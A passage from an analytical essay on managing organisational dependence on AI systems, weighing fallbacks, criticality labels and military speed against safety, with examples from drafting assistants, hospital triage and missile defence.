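If the comparison is roughly right, giving human drivers a tenth of those miles to keep them in practice would have caused about five additional serious crashes.

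RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes a similar argument about delay. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures. In one, Americans could buy self-driving cars from 2020, when they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and the cars then improved with experience. This saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. Waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars saved only 580,000. The size of the gap depends on assumptions about how fast the cars improve and how many people buy them. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably somewhere between these two options.

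This is a strong argument against using a good AI system less, but a weak one against having a fallback. The hospital service can use its planner every day and still keep a dispatcher who can replace it. It does count against having dispatchers plan every urgent route by hand. If the planner gets blood to patients an hour sooner, planning by hand would delay blood by an hour every day to avoid failures on a few days a year.

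### The "not critical" label

An organisation that has lowered an AI system's criticality may decide it no longer needs to test the system carefully. Safety standards can encourage this. Half of the 36 combinations in the car makers' grid get no safety level, so functions that fall under them need only ordinary quality control.

For the hospital service, this could undo the benefit of the fallback. Suppose the service tested new versions of the planner less carefully because a dispatcher could take over, and the planner's failures doubled from ten to twenty a year. With the fallback alone, the service would have 6.8 failed days a year, not counting practice, which is more than the 6.2 it had with no protection. Most of the increase would come from silent failures.

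A label can also be right for one purpose and misleading for another. Lohn lists anti-missile defence among the examples of aviation's levels C and D, the two least strict levels that have a stated failure rate. These levels reflect the danger to the aircraft, and a failure of its missile defences doesn't by itself bring it down. But the crew may depend on those defences completely when someone fires a missile. The organisation should therefore record what the label refers to and, whatever the label is, keep testing for silent failures and for harm the AI can do directly.

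### Rivals who depend on AI completely

In a war, the side that relies fully on AI may win before its AI fails. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), describes military AI in its January AI strategy as a race in which "speed wins". The department tells its leaders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. It wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive testing requirements not set by law.

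Some of these orders would make the military more dependent on AI. Staff have to redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when those procedures were created. Officials will review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, which could discourage drills that maintain manual skills. But the department also requires modular systems, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. The department may therefore become less dependent on any one model, even as it relies more on AI in general.

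Some evidence supports the value of speed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US commanders used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

Protections also differ in how much they slow the work. A fallback that staff use only when the AI fails requires money and practice time, but it causes almost no delay on other days. Even a check may require extra staff more than extra time. If a person spent an hour checking each of the 1,000 targets, about 42 people would have to be working at any moment. Each target would wait at least an hour, which matters for a moving missile launcher but not for a bridge. The competition argument is therefore strongest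 against protections that delay urgent decisions every day.

Rushing adoption can also undermine it. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption, but argue that operators will learn to distrust and bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has studied. In May, the department raised the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. It also missed its July deadline for the strategy's first demonstrations.

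The removal of Claude is harder to interpret. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems and that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. However, the reports they link to as evidence of the struggle date from March, and the BBC's sources had said by early October that the removal was complete. Even so, the removal took seven months, during which a rival could have taken advantage of the disruption.

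In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, advised militaries to keep machine learning out of target selection, the firing of weapons and most command and intelligence work, at least in the near future. It recommended using machine learning for logistics, maintenance and defence against hackers instead. The group warned that machine learning was easy to fool and ran on insecure computers, and that an attacker who took over one drone might be able to take over every drone with the same software.

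EFF was most worried about automated systems on opposing sides reacting to each other and starting a war by accident. Automated trading had contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, and in 2016 malicious software on cameras and home routers had interrupted major websites for about two hours at a time. Markets and the internet recovered, but EFF doubted that countries could recover in the same way from a chain of mistaken missile launches.

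The paper is eight years old, and AI has become far more capable since, so its case against using AI that makes too many mistakes is weaker now. Its argument about accidental war is less affected, because two systems can each work as designed and still provoke each other. EFF's list also doesn't show which uses create dependence. It places logistics among the safer uses, but an army without fuel can't fight, and Lohn's example of poisoned data was an attack on a supply system.

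EFF and the department disagree mainly about which rare disaster is more likely: losing a war by moving too slowly or starting one by mistake. Neither has enough cases to measure either probability. But the two positions are compatible for much military work, because a commander can use AI at full speed and still have a tested way to continue without it.

### A drafting assistant, hospital triage and missile defence

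| Condition | Drafting assistant | Hospital triage | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A late or clumsy letter | A patient may die | Many people may die |
| Reversibility | High until someone sends the letter | Some, if staff look again | None |
| Time to react | Hours | Minutes | Minutes or seconds |
| Ease of noticing errors | Fairly high for a careful reader | Often low | Low in the time available |
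| Adversary | Rarely | Rarely | Always |
| Alternative | Writing without AI | Nurses' own judgement | Conventional automatic systems |

An office shouldn't pay much to protect itself from losing a drafting assistant. Suppose there are four outages a year, and in each one 20 employees each lose two hours of work, valued at $50 an hour. The loss is $8,000 a year, so a $10,000 annual contract with a second supplier isn't worth it even if it prevents every outage. The office should keep its templates and past letters where staff can reach them without the assistant. It should also restrict what the assistant can send or read.

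In triage, staff decide which emergency patients to treat first. A hospital should leave this decision to nurses and use AI as a second opinion, even though nurses often misjudge urgency. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments and found that staff put about a third of patients at the wrong level of urgency and recognised only 66 per cent of the critically ill.

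AI can help with emergency triage, but the evidence doesn't support leaving the decision to it. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* cites a specialised system that was right 75.7 per cent of the time, against 59.8 per cent for nurses, but recommends adding AI to the standard triage scale rather than replacing the scale. General chatbots did less well in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), where the best of seven models chose the same triage level as the doctors in about 62 per cent of 39,375 Greek cases. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect test, since the doctors may be wrong.

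If a nurse and an AI system each missed a third of critically ill patients independently, both would miss only one in nine. They probably tend to miss some of the same kinds of patients, so the real figure would be higher. Nurses should rate each patient before they see the AI's rating, which makes the two opinions more independent and keeps the nurses in practice. When nurses already do this work every day, keeping them as a fallback takes few extra resources. Staff should also re-examine people in the waiting room, which can catch a mistake while it is still reversible.

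The hospital also has to watch how many patients it accepts. In the three American departments, nurses still made the final decision, but after adopting the AI, the departments treated about 43 more patients a day without more staff or space. If the AI stopped, the nurses could still sort the patients, but the departments might not be able to treat them all in time.

Missile defence justifies the most spending on lower dependence, but a person following a manual procedure may be too slow to replace the AI. A military should keep a conventional automatic system that can intercept missiles without the AI, with its own sensors where possible. The military also needs an independent check against false alarms. If an AI system tracked 100,000 harmless objects a day and mistook only one in a million for a missile, it would raise a false alarm every ten days on average.

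Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent many of these errors but let more real missiles through. The right balance depends on what a false alarm would lead to. Firing an interceptor at a false target over empty sea wastes an expensive weapon, so the system can act on weaker evidence there than near an airline route. The possible harm from striking back at another country is so great and permanent that the military should follow EFF's advice and keep the AI out of that decision. People should decide from evidence that doesn't come from the AI, even if this takes some of the few minutes they have.
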